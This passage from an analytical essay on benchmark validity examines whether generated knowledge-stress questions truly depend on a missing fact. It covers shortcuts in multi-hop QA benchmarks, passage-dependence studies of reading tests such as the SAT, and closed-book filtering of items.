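The calculation also wrongly assumes that the sampled items are independent. The 468 text items come from 78 failures, an average of six each, so one bad K0 can spoil every question built from it. This is a known problem with generated benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in newer benchmarks built from them, sometimes across many generated variants.

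*WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents that find information in documents, tables and graphs, reports a larger audit of a similar question. Three annotators reviewed 200 items and agreed unanimously that each one needed every source the benchmark's designers had marked as necessary. By the same calculation, the defect rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, though half of the items had only one marked source.

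### How the models scored

These are the scores of all ten models, in percent. The overall score is the average of the five splits, weighted by their size.

| Model | Text, knowledge | Text, reasoning | Graph, knowledge | Graph, reasoning | Table, reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 54.2 | 75.5 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.2 | 23.7 | 13.9 | 53.4 | 80.9 | 37.4 |
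| QwQ-32B | 17.9 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 50.7 | 74.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 10.0 | 49.6 | 73.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.7 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.4 | 21.1 | 27.8 | 51.3 | 44.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7 | 21.6 | 13.0 | 50.7 | 54.1 | 28.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 32.9 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 51.8 | 47.6 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 55.0 | 50.3 | 27.7 |
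| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 24.7 |

(The paper's running text gives overall scores of 48.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.8% for QwQ-32B, but these don't match the averages of their splits.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge-stress is the main weakness of current models, especially on text. Their table supports this for graphs, where every model did much worse on the knowledge-stress items. But on text, six of the ten models did at least slightly better on those items, and Gemini did about twice as well.

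The low scores on text reasoning-stress items are surprising, because the sources average only about 400 tokens and contain everything the solver needs. The marking may partly explain them, since an answer counts as correct only if it matches the gold answer exactly, and some gold answers are hard to match. One printed example has a thirteen-word gold answer, so a solver could easily give the right answer in different words and get no credit.

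### Removing parts of the pipeline

Chen and colleagues also generated items with one part of the pipeline missing, gave them to DeepSeek-V3.2, and asked people to rate them. These comparisons show which parts make the benchmark hard, though an easy item isn't necessarily a bad one. The first three columns are DeepSeek's scores and the last two are the human ratings, all in percent.

| Version | Text | Graph | Table | Answerable | Faithful to card |
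|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 14.8 | 33.2 | 50.3 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| Without error analysis | 68.9 | 40.3 | 61.7 | 90.0 | 48.0 |
| Without the reviewers | 11.7 | 43.1 | 39.2 | 92.0 | 84.0 |
| Knowledge-stress items only | 15.6 | 15.7 | – | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| The same, without K0 | 66.7 | 83.6 | – | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| The same, with changes to the source allowed | 32.1 | 23.8 | – | 84.0 | 92.0 |
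| Reasoning-stress items only | 13.9 | 55.0 | 50.3 | 97.3 | 91.3 |
| The same, without an invented source | 59.7 | 61.8 | 54.5 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| The same, without a planned inference | 56.8 | 66.5 | 34.1 | 98.0 | 80.0 |

Removing K0 made by far the biggest difference to the knowledge-stress items, raising DeepSeek's score from 15.6% to 66.7% on text and from 15.7% to 83.6% on graphs. This is the best evidence in the paper that K0 works as intended. The generating model usually writes questions that DeepSeek can't answer when it has K0. Without K0, it has little to work from except the source, so it tends to write questions that can be answered from the source. But these scores are averages, so they can't show that any particular item depends on K0.

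The same row of the table casts doubt on the human ratings. The annotators passed 98% of the items written without K0, almost the same as with it. If they were using the special meaning of "answerable", they judged that nearly all of these questions required a fact missing from the source. Yet DeepSeek answered five out of six of the graph questions. It might have known the missing facts, but this is unlikely for a model that scored 15.7% on the regular items. More probably, most of the questions didn't need a missing fact, and the annotators either didn't notice or were using "answerable" in its ordinary sense. Either way, the perfect human score for the regular knowledge-stress items is weaker evidence of dependence on a missing fact than it appears.

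The annotators' rating fell to 84% when the pipeline was free to rewrite the source, which could introduce the missing fact. Oddly, this change raised DeepSeek's score much less than removing K0 did, so which change did more damage depends on whether we judge by the human ratings or by DeepSeek's scores.

The two reviewers seem useful. Without them, the share of items that people rated as answerable fell from 98.4% to 92%. DeepSeek's scores on text and tables also fell, probably because more of the unreviewed items were faulty. But its score on graphs rose by ten points, as one would expect if the reviewers had been removing questions with shortcuts.

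In the reasoning branch, DeepSeek scored 13.9% on text with invented sources and 59.7% without them. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that models had been using their memory of real entities. That is plausible, though invented sources may also be harder to read or have gold answers that are harder to match. Chen and colleagues also write that items became noticeably easier without the planned inference, but on tables, removing it lowered DeepSeek's score from 50.3% to 34.1%.

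### Why GPT-5.2 can answer questions built on its own failures

GPT-5.2 correctly answered 26.9% of the text knowledge-stress items (about 126 questions) and 10.0% of the graph items (about 43). It should have failed nearly all of them if every diagnosis was right and every new question depended on K0.

One explanation is that GPT-5.2 had already stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested GPT-5.2 on facts from Wikipedia and found that more than 70% of its errors concerned facts it had stored but failed to recall. A new question might prompt the model to recall such a fact when the seed did not. Rewording alone probably doesn't help much, since the study found no significant effect of phrasing across 13 models. The direction of the question matters more. Without thinking first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when a question followed the order of the original text and 74%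 when the question was reversed. If this explains a correct answer, the item may still depend on K0, but it was wrong to describe GPT-5.2 as lacking the fact.

GPT-5.2 may also have answered the seed correctly but been marked wrong. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about what the Australian dollar is called, with the gold answer "AUD". Exact matching marks "Australian dollar" wrong. A model marked wrong for this reason would have no trouble with a follow-up question.

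In other cases, the source may have contained the fact, and GPT-5.2 may have misread it the first time but not the second. The item was then never knowledge-stress. The new question may also have a shortcut, like the one in the Winchester example. At least one of the printed text examples can be answered from its source without K0. Only these two explanations mean that the item does not depend on a missing fact.

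Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. GPT-5.2 might also have an advantage on questions it wrote. When Chen and colleagues used cheaper models to generate the questions, the ranking of the tested models stayed largely the same, but Gemini 3 did particularly well on questions from Gemini 2.5.

The scores alone don't show how many of the correct answers each explanation accounts for, so they don't establish that 26.9% of the text items are defective. GPT-5.2 got 90% of the graph items wrong, but that doesn't prove those items depend on the missing fact, because a model can have the fact and still make a mistake in the remaining steps or decline to answer.

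Many of the gold answers may be wrong, too. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 items from ComplexWebQuestions, the benchmark that supplied the graph seeds, and judged only 49.33% of them correct. They found wrong answers, outdated answers and ambiguous questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 250 HotpotQA questions. They removed 86 as badly written or too open-ended to mark reliably, and corrected the answers to 4 more.

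Selecting seeds by failure makes this worse, because a strong model is especially likely to be marked wrong on an item whose gold answer is wrong. Suppose that 10 seeds in 100 have wrong gold answers, and that a model answers 81 of the other 90 correctly. It will seem to have failed 19 seeds, 10 of them because the gold answer is wrong. Similarly, Vendrow and colleagues found that more than half of the models' failures came from faulty items on most of the fifteen benchmarks they examined. To find those items, they had people inspect every question that at least one model got wrong. Chen and colleagues use failures to find hard questions, and describe no such inspection of the seeds.

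The graph split is the most vulnerable to faulty seeds. GPT-5.2's knowledge-stress failures make up 28.5% of that split's seeds, and about half of the items in the seed benchmark may be faulty, so in the worst case faulty seeds could account for all of these failures. For example, the older benchmark behind ComplexWebQuestions includes the question of who is president of Peru now, and its listed answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. If GPT-5.2 named a later president, the pipeline would record a missing fact and write a false K0. Models with up-to-date knowledge would then fail the new questions, and their low scores would look just like evidence that the questions depend on a missing fact.

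## What it means for a question to depend on a fact

Scores alone can't show that a question depends on a missing fact, because a wrong gold answer also lowers them. Dependence must therefore be defined without scores, in terms of the source S, the fact f, and the background knowledge B that every solver may use. An answer is possible, given some information, if it doesn't contradict that information.

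- The source is sufficient if S and B leave exactly one possible answer.
- The question depends on f if S, B and f together leave exactly one possible answer, but S and B alone leave more than one.

For the Venn item, S is the sentence that places her grave in Tarrick. B includes the rules that every village is in exactly one county and that someone buried in a village is buried in its county. Together, S and B don't rule out any county. Adding "Tarrick is in Ashmere" leaves only Ashmere, so the question depends on that fact.

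Whether a question depends on a fact can change with the choice of B. If B contained an encyclopedia, the Meitner question would not depend on the withheld fact, because B would already include the fact that her grave is in Hampshire. But Gu and colleagues don't count facts about particular named things as general knowledge, and if B follows their rule, the question does depend on the withheld fact. This holds even if a solver remembers the county, because the definition refers to B, not to the solver's memory.

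### Support sets

A fact can be part of the intended solution without being necessary, because the answer may also follow from other facts. A support set is a set of facts that, together with B, determines the answer, but no longer does if any one of the facts is removed. A question can have several support sets of different sizes. A fact is necessary only if it is in all of them, since otherwise a solver can use a set that lacks it.

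Suppose that Tarrick is on an invented island, and that a writer can choose from these facts:

1. Orla Venn is buried in Tarrick.
2. Tarrick is in Ashmere.
3. Tarrick is in the district of Lowmoor.
4. All of Lowmoor is in Ashmere.

The table shows three versions of the item. In each, the source leaves out fact 2 and includes a complete list of the island's counties.

| Version | Counties | Facts in the source | Possible answers | Support sets if fact 2 is added | Is fact 2 necessary? |
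|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | Ashmere, Corrin, Pell | 1 | Ashmere, Corrin, Pell | {1, 2} | Yes |
| Two paths | Ashmere, Corrin, Pell | 1, 3, 4 | Ashmere | {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4} | No |
| One county | Ashmere | 1 | Ashmere | {1, 2} and {1, county list} | No |

In the one-path version, the source doesn't restrict which county Tarrick is in, so all three remain possible. In the two-path version, facts 3 and 4 already imply that Tarrick is in Ashmere. In the one-county version, the source has no information about Tarrick's county, but every village is in some county and Ashmere is the only one, so the answer follows by elimination.

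To make the two-path version unanswerable, a writer has to break both support sets, for example by leaving out facts 2 and 3. Putting either fact back would then determine the answer, so by the definition, the question now depends on each of them. A question can therefore depend on a fact even though another fact could take its place.

Real questions often have gaps that several facts could fill. *What's Missing* (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2019) studied school science questions that come with one useful fact but require another. One question asks which of four things would let the most heat travel through. The given fact is that metal lets heat through, and the missing one is that a steel spoon is made of metal. Crowdworkers asked to write the missing facts often linked the question directly to the answer and skipped the given fact. For instance, "steel spoons let heat through" would answer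 the question without mentioning metal.

Under Chen and colleagues' strict standard, solving a knowledge-stress item "necessarily requires" the missing fact K0. But K0 is a conclusion, so a solver could work it out from other facts instead of recalling it. The most sensible reading is therefore that K0 must follow from every support set.

### Checking dependence with a program

If the list of facts is complete, a program can determine whether a question depends on one of them. A simple method is path search, which treats each fact as an arrow, such as one from Tarrick to Lowmoor. To test whether the question depends on fact 2, the program deletes that fact's arrow, starts at Orla Venn, follows every remaining arrow and checks whether it reaches a county.

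In the one-path version, the search stops at Tarrick, correctly indicating that fact 2 is necessary. In the two-path version, it reaches Ashmere through Lowmoor. But in the one-county version, it also stops at Tarrick, and the program wrongly marks the question as depending on fact 2. Path search could enforce Chen and colleagues' rule against shortcut paths in graphs, but it would miss answers that follow by elimination.

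A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, handles all three versions. Here it looks for a county for Tarrick that fits every fact in the source but makes the answer something other than Ashmere. In the one-path version it finds Corrin, so the source is not sufficient. In the other two versions it finds nothing, so fact 2 is redundant. A second run with fact 2 added should find no alternative in any version, which would confirm that the fact settles the answer.

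### QuestBench: problems with one missing value

Li, Kim and Wang (2025) used checks like these to build *QuestBench*, a benchmark in which the solver must identify the missing information. Each problem has variables, constraints that relate them, some known values and a target. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target, meaning its source is insufficient.

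In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then y = x₀ − x₁. The problem gives x₁ = 1 but not x₀, so the solver should ask for x₀.

QuestBench covers logic, planning and school math. Its underspecified problems all need just one more value. The logic problems use rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". A program first finds the combinations of known properties that would make the target property true, and those that would make it false. It then looks for a pair, one of each kind, that differs in only one property, and withholds that property. It discards the problem if the remaining properties already settle the target. The program has therefore checked that every problem it keeps can't be answered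 from the information given, but could be if the withheld property were added.

One more value is enough to solve each of these problems, but different values may work. If Janet's eggs had come in full boxes of six, either the number of boxes or the number of eggs would be enough, so neither one specifically would be necessary. Li and colleagues allow for this by accepting any variable that would determine the target.

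These problems are easy for an ordinary search program. A search ten steps deep identified a correct variable in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. The language models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored at most 49.9% and 47.3%.

### Relevance, difficulty and ambiguity

A fact can be relevant to a question without being necessary. "Orla Venn was born in Ashmere" is about the right person and the right county, but it doesn't establish where she is buried. Information can also be missing without affecting the answer. In some of QuestBench's planning problems, the solver doesn't know where every block is at the start, but the shortest plan is the same in every possible case, so the correct response is that the solver needs no further information.

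Relevance and sufficiency are easy to confuse because they often go together in test data. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of complete and incomplete passage sets from an existing benchmark. When they made the incomplete set by deleting a needed passage, a simple program that used only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, ranked the complete set higher in about 92% of pairs. Deleting the passage had also made the set less relevant to the question. When they instead changed a name in one passage, which breaks the chain of facts but leaves the overlap almost unchanged, the figure fell to about 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

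How hard a question is does not determine whether it depends on a fact, either. The one-path Venn question is impossible to answer with certainty without fact 2 and trivial with it, while a long logic puzzle can be very hard even when nothing is missing. Recognizing what is missing is also a different task from solving the completed problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved at least one completed version of 1,120 of QuestBench's 1,150 logic problems, but identified a correct missing property in only 30.8% of them. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two tasks, because the model could pass the completed problems by guessing, since their answers are true or false and some come in several versions.

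Li and colleagues also separate missing information from ambiguity. An ambiguous question has several readings, each with an answer. If the island had two people called Orla Venn, and the source gave a county for each grave, the solver would have all the facts about the island and only not know which Venn the question was about.

The Meitner item is partly ambiguous in this sense. A reader who knows of all four Bramleys can read the source in four ways, each of which gives a county. For this reader, the withheld fact mainly settles which village the name refers to. The Venn item is not ambiguous in this way, because there is only one Tarrick and its county is missing.

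### Logical and behavioral dependence

The definition so far describes logical dependence, a relation between a question and a body of information. Behavioral dependence means that a particular solver answers correctly with the fact and incorrectly without it. Removing information and asking the question again measures behavioral dependence.

Either kind of dependence can occur without the other. The Meitner question logically depends on the withheld fact, but a model that learned her burial place during training will answer correctly anyway. In the two-path version of the Venn item, fact 2 is logically redundant, but a weak solver might fail to combine facts 3 and 4 and then succeed when given fact 2. That failure would be reasoning-stress, because the source was sufficient. An evaluator who saw only that adding a fact corrected the answer could easily mistake the failure for missing knowledge.

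Human readers can also answer questions without facts that are logically necessary. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this on HotpotQA in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. Each HotpotQA question comes with two paragraphs that a solver should need and eight irrelevant ones. They gave graduate students 200 questions with one of the two needed paragraphs withheld. The students' F1 score was 82.1, compared with 87.4 for another group that saw all ten paragraphs.

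One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was set up to protect. Readers are meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can pick the answer without knowing anything about the reserve. This resembles the one-county version of the Venn item, except that the source doesn't state that the bonobo is the only candidate. A constraint solver therefore could not make this inference, although almost any reader would.

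Min and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions of this two-step type by whether answering them required both paragraphs. Only 27 of them did. Another 35 were like the bonobo question, mostly because just one paragraph described the right type of thing. In 26, one part of the question gave enough information to make the rest unnecessary. Of the remaining 12, 8 needed only one step and 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

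Making the irrelevant paragraphs more tempting helps less once a model has trained on similar ones. When Min and colleagues chose new irrelevant paragraphs to fool a model that reads each paragraph separately, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on paragraphs chosen the same way, its score rose to 60.1.

### Disconnected reasoning

These results show that models can skip steps, but not how much of an ordinary model's score comes from doing so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, set out to measure this. In one of their examples, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model should find the year, 1947, and use it to pick out India. But if only one passage mentions a country's independence, the model can choose India without looking for the year. They call this disconnected reasoning,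 because the model doesn't use one fact to select the other.

To test a two-fact question, they remove one of the needed facts and ask the model the question, then put it back, remove the other and ask again. They keep whichever answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, the model didn't need to see the two facts together.

For longer questions, they divide the needed facts into two groups and remove each group in turn. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n facts, and success with any of them counts as disconnected reasoning, so a four-fact question gives a model seven chances.

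XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA. According to the test, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts, about as many as for a much simpler model. Most of the apparent progress in multi-step reasoning came from models getting better at disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the facts.

A model's memory can distort this test. A model that already knows the Cold War began in 1947 could connect that date to India correctly, even with the passage about the Cold War removed. The test would then count good reasoning as disconnected, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge.

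As a remedy, they also proposed adding versions of each question's source with needed facts removed, which the model must identify as insufficient. It gets no credit for the right answer unless it classifies every version correctly. A model that doesn't use the connection between facts has difficulty detecting when one is missing. With this change, the score that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

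### MuSiQue

The same group then built a benchmark in which each step should need the one before it. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability r. A model that works through all k steps succeeds with probability at most pᵏ, while one that skips to the last step succeeds with probability r, however long the question is. If p is 0.9 and there are four steps, pᵏ is about 0.66, so a model does better by skipping steps whenever r is higher than that. The benchmark should keep r well below pᵏ.

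One method builds multi-step questions from existing single-step ones. It can chain two questions if the answer to the first is a named thing that the second mentions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The two questions must come with different paragraphs, and the final answer must not appear in the first question.

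A chain like this can still have a shortcut, so they filter the pairs. They blank out the linking name, which leaves "Who succeeded [blank]?", and give models this question with ten paragraphs. They drop the pair if the models can still find the answer, or if the models can answer the opening question without any text. 26.5% of the closing questions and 74.5% of the opening ones passed.

The surviving pairs form chains and branching structures of two to four steps, and crowdworkers used these to write about 25,000 questions. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The irrelevant paragraphs originally supported other single-step questions, so they tend to contain plausible candidate answers, which makes it harder to answer by elimination.

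The filters test how models behave, as a substitute for checking a logical condition. A pair passes if particular models fail to answer, which doesn't prove that the answer can't be found without the linking name. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering on the finished validation questions, using models trained on the finished benchmark, 79.0% of the closing questions passed. The better-prepared models answered the remaining fifth or so without the linking name, or came close enough that the questions failed the filter.

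A second version of the benchmark pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, in which none of the source paragraphs contain the answer to one randomly chosen step. This is safer than deleting only the paragraph marked as necessary, because other paragraphs may mention the same answer. One of the researchers checked 50 items from this version and agreed with 45 of the labels on whether the source was sufficient.

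Second paths occur in MuSiQue, the benchmark Han and colleagues used to compare deleting passages with changing names. They tried to break a chain by changing a name in 504 validation items, and in 30 of these another passage restored the chain.

MuSiQue was nevertheless much harder to answer by shortcuts than HotpotQA. A strong model of the time could score 37.8 on MuSiQue through disconnected reasoning, compared with 68.8 on HotpotQA. A model trained to answer from the question alone scored 4.6 on MuSiQue and 19.6 on HotpotQA.

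Newer models can do far better without the paragraphs. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B scored 26.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

The filters did little to prevent this. Trivedi and colleagues tested whether models could answer without the text, but only on the first question of each chain, and the models they used had memorized far less than current ones. The questions still logically depend on their paragraphs, as long as B excludes facts about named people and places. But a model that has memorized that Sam Nujoma was Namibia's first president, and who succeeded him, can answer without reading either paragraph.

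## Taking the source away and asking again

If a model can answer a MuSiQue question without its paragraphs, a right answer doesn't show that the model read them. The obvious way to find such questions is a removal test, in which you take information away, ask again, and see whether solvers still answer correctly. Education researchers did this with school reading tests decades before anyone tried it on language models, and they had many of the same problems.

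### Reading tests without the reading

Education researchers use the term "passage dependence" for how far a correct answer depends on having read the passage. *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component* (Liang, 2019) traces research on it to the 1930s. In 1964, Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would get 6 right on average. The students averaged 8.34.

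The largest study in Liang's review is Tuinman's, from 1973–74. Tuinman gave five major reading tests to 9,451 pupils in grades 4 to 6, with and without the passages. Blind guessing would have scored 25%, but the pupils' average scores without the passages ranged from 32% to 50%.

The type of text affects how well people can answer questions without it. In 2012, Sparfeldt and colleagues gave 764 fourth graders questions from PIRLS, an international reading test. Without the texts, the children did no better than chance on questions about two stories, but they beat chance on an informational text. When they saw only the answer options, they never beat chance. Current models are much better at answering from the options alone, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC this way.

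Questions about details tend to depend on the passage more than inferential questions do. In a 1980 study by Duffelmeyer, about 67% of the factual questions depended on the passage, and about 50% of the inferential ones did. Liang found the same pattern among 343 Chinese eleventh graders. Questions about the main idea or the meaning of a word depended on the passage least. This makes sense because a reader can often infer something plausible from general knowledge, while a detail such as Tarrick's county is arbitrary.

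A reading test can fail to measure comprehension if its questions can be answered without the passage. Keenan and Betjemann found in 2006 that undergraduates who hadn't seen the passages could still beat chance on 86% of the questions in the Gray Oral Reading Test. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on questions of this kind, but worse on those that depended on the passage.

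### The dispute over the SAT

The best-known argument about passage dependence concerned the SAT, the American college admission test. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students. The students scored well above chance without the passages, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better. How hard a question was without its passage was also related to how hard it was for ordinary test takers. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task depended substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

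Freedle and Kostin, two researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which develops the SAT, disagreed. In *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994), they tried to predict how hard each question was from 65 features, 46 of the passages and 19 of the questions. According to a reply by Katz and colleagues, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the passage features accounted for a substantial part of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features for little. Freedle and Kostin took this as evidence that the passages matter. However, they used more than twice as many passage features as question features, which gave the passage features more chances to fit the data by accident.

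Their later objection is more useful for designing a removal test. SAT questions come in sets about the same passage, and each question contains hints about the others. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), Freedle and Kostin showed that students without the passage guessed a larger share of the questions correctly in larger sets. The students could combine the hints to work out what the passage was about.

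Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the 1994 SAT, without the passages, and asked how they worked out their answers. The students most often reported choosing answers that fit the other questions, or using the whole set of questions to reconstruct the missing passage's theme. These strategies also worked better than the others.

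Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that the 350 students without passages in this study beat chance but did worse than 10,000 others who had taken the test with the passages. The gap on any single question was at most 21 percentage points. This gap probably understates how much the passages helped, because the students without them had above-average verbal ability. A fair comparison needs the same solvers in both conditions, or two groups of equal ability.

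Katz, Johnson and Pohl (1999), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, found that students still scored much better than chance on the new test without the passages. The researchers judged more than 60% of the questions to be flawed.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Freedle and Kostin were defending the test as a measure of reading ability, and a question can still rank students sensibly when they don't need the passage, because good readers are probably also good at working out what a missing passage said. But a benchmark designer who wants to know whether a question depends on a particular fact can't treat a sensible ranking as evidence that it does.

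Hints between questions are easier to avoid in benchmarks, because researchers can give a model one question at a time. This matters for generated items like those in *StressEval*, where one failure produces about six text questions on the same subject. If they were all in one prompt, one question might contain a fact that was deliberately left out of another.

### Putting a number on it

The simplest index of passage dependence for an item is accuracy with the source minus accuracy without it. If 80% of solvers answer correctly with the source and 50% without it, the index is 0.30.

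Another formula, Pyrczak's index from 1972, is the accuracy expected by chance minus the accuracy without the passage, so it is negative when people do better than chance without the passage. Tuinman objected that this ignores how people do with the passage, and instead proposed 1 minus the ratio of accuracy without the passage to accuracy with it.

On multiple-choice items, all these figures include lucky guesses. If solvers either know the answer or guess at random, the share who know it is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the measured accuracy and c is the accuracy expected by chance. With four options, c is 0.25, so a measured accuracy of 80% becomes 73% after correction, 50% becomes 33%, and 25% becomes zero.

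The table compares two four-option items. Solvers can often answer item A without the source. Item B is hard, and without the source they can only guess.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the source | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy without the source | 50% | 25% |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Tuinman's ratio | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Difference after correcting for chance | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ratio after correcting for chance | 0.55 | 1.00 |

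The simple difference makes item A look twice as dependent on the source as item B, even after correcting for chance. Tuinman's ratio makes them look equally dependent. Only the corrected ratio shows that every solver who knew the answer to item B needed the source, while almost half of those who knew the answer to item A didn't need it.

The difference is low for item B because few solvers succeed even with the source. A low index can therefore mean that an item is easy without the source or that it is hard with it. In 1977, Scherich and Hanna tested about 1,600 pupils on the Nelson Reading Skills Test and got a low index for many questions, apparently because the pupils found them difficult and having the passages didn't help.

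The choice of index may not affect which questions look worst. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, ranked 60 questions by four indices, including Pyrczak's and Tuinman's, and got very similar orders. But values from different indices can't be compared directly, and any index is unreliable when few solvers have tried the question.

The correction for chance also assumes that solvers guess blindly. A solver who can rule out two of the four options will be right half the time, which the formula converts to knowing the answer a third of the time. This is acceptable when the aim is to find items that reveal something about the answer, because being able to rule out options without the source is itself a sign of a flaw.

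Test developers have been slow to adopt these checks because they require many people to answer the questions without the passage. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes using language models instead of people, and tries this on 79 PIRLS questions about 12 passages. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, use a similar idea to evaluate German reading questions written by Llama 2 and GPT-4. Their measure, "text informativity", combines how well solvers can answer with the text and how well they can guess without it.

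A model is an imperfect stand-in for a schoolchild. It knows far more than a ten-year-old and may have seen the passages in training, so it can answer questions that a child could not. This matters much less when the test is meant for models.

### Partial-input baselines

The equivalent of the SAT experiment in machine reading research is a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each item. Kaushik and Lipton applied it to five popular reading benchmarks in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). They trained some models on the questions alone and others on the passages alone, and both kinds often did surprisingly well. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories with questions, models that never saw the question got more than half the answers right. Another benchmark, made from children's books, supplied 20 story sentences with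 each question, but a model did about as well with only the last sentence.

These models had trained on each benchmark, so they could learn patterns in it, such as which answers were common. A general-purpose model that answers closed-book has usually had no such training and relies more on general knowledge. A benchmark can therefore pass one test and fail the other, as MuSiQue did when Llama-3.3-70B answered many of its questions from memory.

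Answering correctly without the source is clear evidence that an item is flawed, as long as luck can't explain it, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the item is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made this point about failure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019), using artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no partial-input baseline could find.

For example, suppose the answer to each yes/no question in a set is "yes" when the question and the source are both long or both short, and "no" otherwise. If all four combinations of length are equally common, a model that sees only the question or only the source can do no better than chance. But a model that sees both can get every answer right by comparing their lengths, without reading either.

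Feng and colleagues found such patterns in real data too. In the SNLI dataset, a model must judge whether the first sentence of a pair supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had labeled some pairs "hard" because a model that saw only the second sentence got them wrong. When Feng and colleagues added simple patterns from the first sentence, the model could solve 15% of the hard pairs.

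The bonobo question from HotpotQA would probably pass a closed-book test too, because its shortcut appears only when the solver also has the paragraphs.

### How many attempts it takes

A few closed-book attempts may miss a shortcut that more attempts could reveal. If a solver has probability p of answering an item correctly without the source on each attempt, it will fail all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

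| Closed-book success rate | Survives 1 attempt | Survives 3 attempts | Survives 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

An item that the solver gets right 20% of the time without the source has about a 51% chance of surviving three attempts. Suppose a writer starts with 1,000 items, 300 of this kind and 700 that nobody can answer without the source. After three attempts per item, about 154 of the 300 will remain, making up 18% of the benchmark. After ten attempts, about 32 will remain, or 4%.

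A few failures in a row are weak evidence that a solver can't answer an item. By the same formula, a solver that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten straight failures lower this limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

But more attempts aren't always better. If an item has four options, a solver that guesses at random has a 94% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. A rule that discards any item a solver ever gets right would throw away nearly all of a good multiple-choice benchmark. Estimating the success rate and comparing it with chance works better for these items. For questions with open answers, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, even one success suggests that the question may not depend on the source.

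Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeating the question adds almost no information. Asking different models helps, but a rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

### RECON's filter

*RECON* (Arya, 2026) uses three models for this. The benchmark tests whether models can keep track of long, changing case files. It has 1,604 questions about 24 invented criminal, medical and financial investigations, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. A program builds each case and computes the answers, and a language model then writes the case up as prose.

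Arya gave every question to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the case file, at temperature zero. It removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models answered correctly, which left 1,414 for the main evaluation.

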